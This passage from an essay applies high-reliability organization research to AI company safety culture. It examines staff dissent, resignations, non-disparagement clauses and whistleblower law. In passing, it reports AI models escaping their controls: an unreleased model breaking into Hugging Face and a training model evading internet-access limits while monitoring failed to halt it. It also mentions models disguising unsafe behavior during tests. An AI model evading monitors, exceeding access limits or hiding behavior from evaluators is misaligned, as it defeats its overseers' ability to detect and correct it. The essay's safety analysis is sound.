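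Even if Perrow is right that accidents are inevitable, the five principles could still make them rarer. Cutting the yearly risk from one in 20 to one in 200 would be a major achievement for a chemical plant. It is less reassuring for AI, where many safety researchers fear that a single accident could be irreversible.

### What AI writers have taken from Weick

Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, was early to apply this research to AI. He focused mainly on organizations that *use* AI, and he drew three lessons from the 1999 paper. First, people and machines should together form a high-reliability organization, with the AI watching for anomalies and near misses in its own behavior and the human team's. Second, nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organization can't be highly reliable. Third, AI systems should monitor the human team for problems such as complacency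 and overconfidence, and should have the power to halt operations.

His example for the second lesson is face recognition. At 15 public events, the South Wales police's system correctly flagged 234 people with outstanding warrants and raised 2,451 false alarms, so 91% of its alarms were wrong. A police force can cope with that many false alarms if officers carefully check every match, but an officer with a body camera who is facing someone who may be armed cannot.

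The LessWrong post focused more on companies that *build* AI. Its author spent about ten hours on the research and thought several principles, including learning from failures and not oversimplifying, made sense for AI companies. Deference to expertise seemed trickier, because the people who know most about designing AI may not think hardest about how it could go wrong. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues also drew on high-reliability research in their 2023 overview of catastrophic AI risks.

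Two papers from July 2026 show how writers now use high-reliability research. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes eight principles for safety research and links them to Weick and Sutcliffe's principles. Preoccupation with failure becomes a rule that outsiders should try to break any important safety claim. Reluctance to simplify becomes a duty to keep a register of what the researchers don't know. Deference to expertise becomes a reason to bring in outside critics. The code leaves out sensitivity to operations, perhaps because that principle is hard to apply to a research paper.

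Navaie also checked ten published papers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. Nine discussed the remaining risks or uncertainties, but none cited an independent check of its main claim. The sample is tiny and Navaie coded it alone. If the pattern holds, these researchers are fairly honest about the limits of their work but lack independent tests of it.

Kroll and colleagues take less from Weick directly. They cite Weick and Sutcliffe for preoccupation with failure, and other high-reliability research for practices such as cross-checking and investigating accidents without looking for someone to blame. Their main contribution is a warning from the sociologist Susan Silbey that engineers tend to treat culture like an operating system they can install. They argue that culture can make it acceptable for a junior person to object, but whether the objection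 changes anything depends on who has authority and what the organization rewards.

One of their examples is Silicon Valley Bank, whose risk department ran a stress test and found that rising interest rates would hurt the bank's bond portfolio. The department then changed the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, and a run by depositors destroyed it. Someone had found and reported the danger, but the bank was unwilling to act.

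The two papers disagree about what AI safety is for. Navaie wants to prevent catastrophic failures, including loss of human control over advanced AI. Kroll and colleagues dismiss worries about hypothetical future systems as a distraction from harm that AI is already doing. High-reliability research is useful to both because it studies how organizations notice and handle danger of any kind. But people writing about AI seem so far to have adopted its five principles without the three conditions. Kroll and colleagues come closest to including the conditions when they say that being allowed to raise a concern is different from having someone act on it. They propose agreeing in advance that certain concerns will be decisive. This goes further than trust as Campbell describes it, which leaves people free to decide that a report is mistaken.

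### Would these practices work in AI research?

The LessWrong author doubted that lessons from high-reliability research would carry over to AI companies, mainly because power plants, aircraft carriers and hospitals repeat roughly the same tasks and their mistakes usually show up quickly. Checklists and drills work when people already know the right steps. A team training a new kind of AI model often doesn't, so a checklist borrowed from aviation may cover the wrong things. People will fill it in anyway, and as long as nothing visibly goes wrong, they may come to think they are safe.

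Both 2026 papers discuss this danger. Kroll and colleagues warn that documentation can become an expensive ritual, and Navaie warns that compliance can turn into box-ticking. Navaie proposes making pretence risky, for instance by auditing documents at random and choosing by lottery which claims outsiders must test.

The hospital data partly support the doubters. Vogus and Sutcliffe found that safety organizing was associated with fewer errors mainly in units that made extensive use of care pathways (standard plans for treating common conditions). In units that made little use of them, the published coefficients again imply no benefit (−0.29 + 0.82 × 0.51 = +0.13). This is only one study, and the estimate for those units is rough, but it suggests that talking about errors helps most when people share a standard procedure to compare their work with. AI research has few such procedures.

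People can still report errors and learn from them without a settled science. They only need to notice that something surprised them and tell colleagues who want to know. Kroll and colleagues recommend the premortem, which requires no proven checklist. A team imagines that its project has already failed and lists possible reasons, so that people can voice doubts they might otherwise keep to themselves. The LessWrong author suggested looking for closer comparisons than day-to-day flying, such as the design of new aircraft or research on dangerous germs.

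I'd be wrong to call these practices useless, then, but they do depend on people being able to see the errors.

Navaie points out that an advanced AI model may hide unsafe behavior during tests, a problem that aircraft and reactor engineers hardly face. People can't learn from a near miss that nobody notices, and a clean test result may be misleading.

AI companies also do a lot of routine work in which failures show up quickly, such as keeping their services running. Kroll and colleagues describe how Google and other technology firms use site reliability engineering for this work. Leaders agree in advance how much a service may fail before new launches must wait. If the service exceeds that limit, engineers can delay a launch without having to argue the case again. Leaders can usually still overrule them, but the firm deliberately makes this difficult and requires a written review afterwards.

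Even where such methods suit the work, they may take years to establish. The LessWrong author later took the hospital group's nine years as a rough hint of how long a change of culture might take, which is a long time in AI. Site reliability engineering also had an advantage that safety work often lacks, because outages cost the company money and its leaders already wanted fewer of them. Kroll and colleagues think that where safety conflicts with a company's interests, commitment to safety has to come from outside pressure such as regulation.

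## Internal dissent at AI companies judged by the three conditions

Safety and a company's interests collide most visibly when one of its own staff objects to what it is doing. Weick's three conditions suggest an argument about what happens next:

1. Staff often notice a hazard before managers, regulators or the public do.
2. What they notice affects a decision only if they trust their own judgment, report what they saw, and someone with authority takes the report seriously.
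3. Contracts, equity, dismissals and launch schedules can weaken each of these steps.
4. A company that lets this happen will therefore miss dangers that somebody on its payroll has already seen.

Judging dissent at AI companies by these three conditions is an interpretation. Weick was writing about small crews and Campbell about scientists, and the AI staff who have gone public don't use their terms.

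The success rates of the steps in the second premise multiply. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, which doesn't look bad for a single step, only about 51% of the hazards that staff notice (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) will reach a decision.

The first premise is weaker than it seems. 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese account of one employee's resignation, describes two incidents at OpenAI. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and nobody at OpenAI knew at the time. After the company tightened its security, a model in training got around the limits on its internet access. Monitoring software alerted the staff but failed to shut the model down as designed. So no employee was the first to notice either incident. Staff are probably better at noticing slower problems, such as rushed testing or a missing kind of expertise.

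### Honesty: exit terms and the right to warn

In 2024, people leaving OpenAI had a financial reason not to criticize it. Its exit papers included a promise not to disparage the company, and according to Longterm Wiki's summary of a Vox article from that May, the clauses could threaten departing employees' equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence, refused to sign and gave up equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. After a public backlash, Sam Altman, the chief executive, acknowledged that the terms were a problem and promised to revise them.

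A non-disparagement clause damages honesty more than an ordinary confidentiality agreement does. A confidentiality agreement protects particular secrets, such as how a model works, while a non-disparagement clause also bars former employees from voicing opinions that reveal no secret, such as that the company is careless. Their colleagues who still work there don't hear those opinions either.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to drop agreements that bar criticism of the company over risks, set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, and support open criticism. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower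 law was not enough because it mostly protects reports of illegal conduct, and much of what worried them was legal.

Some of this later became policy or law. Anthropic promised in its October 2024 safety policy not to use non-disparagement terms in ways that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models to punish certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to their managers. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

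The law still leaves gaps. Its specific protections cover only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who finds a hazard may have to rely on general whistleblower law. It also protects reports to officials and managers but not to journalists. The company must respond to a report with monthly updates, but it doesn't have to believe the report.

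### Trust: David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI. He led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling severe risks, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. On 3 October 2026 he explained in The Atlantic why he had quit. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his view that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" but now "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care.

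Robinson criticizes what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a model, finding the problems and then fixing them. According to 爱范儿, he argues that this method guarantees occasional failures, which get bigger as the models get more capable. He cites Paul Christiano, who had joined OpenAI's board a few weeks earlier and had written that rapid progress carries a real risk of catastrophic, irreversible loss of control in the very near future. If Christiano is right, Robinson says, companies must get things nearly right the first time, because they may not get a second attempt.

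Robinson wants AI companies to work more like nuclear plants and busy airports, with layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he writes. While at OpenAI, he never met a colleague with experience in aviation safety, nuclear safety or financial risk control. Press accounts of his essay don't mention Weick, but the proposal is close to high-reliability research. His complaint that Silicon Valley is too sure of itself also recalls Weick's attitude of wisdom.

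Trial and error is useful because people learn things from small failures that they hadn't foreseen, and an organization can't study near misses it never has. But this works only while the failures stay small enough to recover from. The Hugging Face break-in happened during testing, so slower launches alone would not have prevented it. The tests themselves needed more care, which supports Robinson's broader point. He also wants a new science of alignment before anyone builds much stronger models, partly because a model may recognize a test and disguise its behavior, a problem that nuclear-style planning can't solve by itself.

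OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. Constantin reports that OpenAI shelved the launch of a new Astra model that same week, which had failed the company's own safety tests.

OpenAI was also pausing training at the time, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). A pause gives people time to check a warning, but it doesn't settle who has the burden of proof. A company could settle that by requiring a safety case, which is an evidence-backed argument that a system is safe. The people who want to proceed would then have to show that the model is safe, and a dissenter would only have to find a flaw in their argument. This works only if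 the reviewers hear from people who disagree.

All this reveals less about trust in Campbell's sense than the headlines suggest. Robinson's complaint, as the press reported it, is about pace and expertise, not a particular warning that managers refused to believe. He describes his former colleagues as people who are "smart, work hard, and try to make good choices". Such colleagues may respect each other's reports and still lack the time to check them. A fixed launch date also makes it harder to act on a warning. The shelved launch shows that OpenAI will sometimes do so anyway, although a failed test is easier to act on than a colleague's unease.

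### Three dismissals

On 2 October, the day before Robinson's essay appeared, the Wall Street Journal reported that three alignment and safety researchers had left OpenAI. OpenAI said it had dismissed them for violating its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. In the statement that 爱范儿 reproduces, a spokesperson said an investigation had confirmed the violations and that the three had damaged the trust the company's work depends on.

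Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist until he left in July, thought the company had disclosed too little. He agreed that safety researchers should not have unlimited freedom to reveal technical secrets. But he said that whether such a drastic step was justified depended heavily on the kind of information.

Achiam is right. Almost any company would have dismissed the three researchers if they had passed on model designs. But if they passed evidence of a hazard to someone who could act on it, OpenAI punished the honesty that Campbell's rule requires. The company's statement does not show which they passed on, so it is not evidence that they were dismissed for dissent.

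The spokesperson also meant something different by trust. OpenAI needs its staff to keep confidences, whereas trust under Campbell's rule means taking one another's reports seriously. Enforcing confidentiality can harm honesty if the remaining staff can't tell what the three did wrong, because an employee may then decide it is safest to share nothing, even with a colleague who ought to know.

### Self-respect: the people who don't write letters

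The closest thing to a first-hand account of pressure on someone's own judgment comes from Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team. He resigned in February 2026 and published the letter he had sent to colleagues. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* quotes him on "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", and Tech Brew (2026) quotes him on "pressures to set aside what matters most". He did not give a specific reason for leaving.

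Sharma's letter is weak evidence that Anthropic's staff lack self-respect in Campbell's sense, because Campbell's rule is about perceptions and Sharma was writing about values. Also, someone who feels pressure to set aside a concern still knows he thinks it matters.

Resignation letters are poor evidence of how often employees defer to their colleagues' judgment. Subjects in Asch's conformity experiments underestimated how often they had yielded to the majority. An engineer who worries about a test result may see that eight capable colleagues are not worried and conclude that she must have misread it. She then has no reason to resign and nothing to publish, so nobody outside the company will hear of her concern, and her colleagues may not either.

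A company could look for reviewers who keep quiet about their concerns or defer to the group. Each reviewer could privately write down the chance of a serious failure before a launch review and again afterwards, and the company could compare these figures with what people said in the meeting. If someone's figure stayed high but she said little, the honesty condition was not met. If it dropped although nobody had given her a new fact or argument, she probably deferred to the group. The exercise would take a few minutes per review and provide better evidence than open letters.

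### Heard and overruled

A manager can take a warning seriously and still reject it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 5% of planned launches are dangerous, and that safety staff object to 80% of the dangerous ones and 20% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 launches, they would object to 40 dangerous ones and 190 safe ones. Only 40 of the 230 objections, or about 17%, would be correct, so a manager who fully respected her staff's judgment should still expect most of their objections to be mistaken.

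Whether a manager should launch despite an objection depends on what is at stake. A 17% chance of an embarrassing bug may be acceptable, but the same chance of an irreversible disaster is not. So when a company launches despite an objection, outsiders can't tell whether its managers disbelieved the report or believed it but were less worried about the danger. Outsiders can learn more from whether the managers asked what the person had seen, looked into it, and explained their decision.

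Many well-known departures were at least partly about what the company's priorities should be. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling future superhuman AI, left in May 2024. Fortune (2024) quotes his complaint that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for quite some time, so they had presumably heard him. Zoë Hitzig left in February 2026 over advertising in ChatGPT. Campbell's rules are for pooling what people have observed, so they can't settle how much revenue a company should give up for safety.

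Forecasts fall somewhere in between. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 because he feared that the companies were racing to build self-improving systems that nobody could control. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes his estimate that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already". His estimate concerns the whole industry, and colleagues with the same facts could reasonably disagree.

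Coxon's general fear was not an unusual view in the industry, either. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for the industry to slow down, and Altman has backed the plan. OpenAI also put Christiano on its board. This is favorable evidence, since staff at these companies can evidently say that AI is dangerous without shocking anyone. It is harder to say that a particular model should not go ahead that week, and the public record contains much less about how managers respond when someone does.

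Most of the public record also comes from people who left. An employee whose warning led to a quiet delay has little reason to write about it publicly, so the record probably makes the companies look worse than they are. But people who still depend on a company for their income may keep their complaints to themselves, which could make the companies look better than they are.

Some readers distrust the leavers for the opposite reason. According to 爱范儿, commenters on the forum Hacker News mocked Robinson for finding his conscience once his stock options were secure, and one person online proposed that everyone who resigns on principle disclose their equity. A defender answered that people without money don't dare to speak, and that having enough money to speak candidly doesn't make someone a liar. The defender has the better argument. Disclosure would still be useful, but if mostly wealthy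 people speak out, that is a reason to worry about what everyone else is holding back.

### Thousands of people, and outsiders

Weick thought respectful interaction happened face to face, but an AI company may have thousands of employees. Size helps in one way, because several people may notice the same hazard. If each report has a 51% chance of getting through and the reports are independent, there is a 76% chance that at least one of two gets through (1 − 0.49<sup>2</sup>). But employees share the same contract, equity plan and launch date, so when one person stays silent, the others are more likely to stay silent too.

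In a larger company, a warning also passes through more people on its way to the top. An engineer may talk frankly with her manager, who then has to describe the problem to a director, who mentions it in a meeting with the chief executive. Each of them can soften it, as the copilots at Tenerife and Washington softened their warnings. The three conditions apply to each conversation, but they set no limit on how many conversations a warning should have to pass through. Letting staff report directly to the board or to a safety reviewer removes some of these steps.

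Outside evaluators don't hold the company's equity or report to its managers, and even where the culture is poor they can find a fault that nobody inside has admitted. This weakens the second premise, since decision-makers can learn of a hazard without any employee speaking up. But evaluators usually test what the company gives them, for as long as it allows. They may never learn that a test was rushed, or that a team dropped a worrying result, unless somebody tells them. OpenAI has promised to work more with outside testers, and that work will therefore be more useful if its staff can talk to them freely.

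### Leaving or staying

In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published the essay *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Leaving has the advantage of depriving the company of skilled labor and of the reassurance that a respected safety researcher provides, and it usually gives the person more freedom to speak. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, came to a similar view about his own work in 2024. In a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity*, he wrote, "I think I can be more effective externally."

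One argument for staying is that only insiders see a failed test or a hurried review while there is still time to act, and what a former employee knows soon goes out of date. Employees can also use the internal channel that California's law requires. Departures also leave the remaining dissenters with fewer allies. Kokotajlo thought resignations had decimated OpenAI's AGI safety staff by August 2024, and Fortune (2024) named eight people who had left, besides Leike and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever.

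Asch's subjects yielded to the majority more often after a partner who had agreed with them left the room, and more often still if he stayed and joined the majority. Judging lines in a classroom is very different from working at an AI company, but the result is relevant to whether a dissenting safety researcher should stay or leave. She probably helps her colleagues more by staying than by leaving if she keeps reporting plainly, but may help them less if she gradually stops objecting.

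Bengio's advice is too general. A researcher might ask whether, in the past year, anything she reported changed a decision or at least got a reasoned answer. If so, she has a good reason to stay. If she has reported hazards plainly and repeatedly and nobody has responded, or if she has noticed herself softening what she says, she should probably leave.
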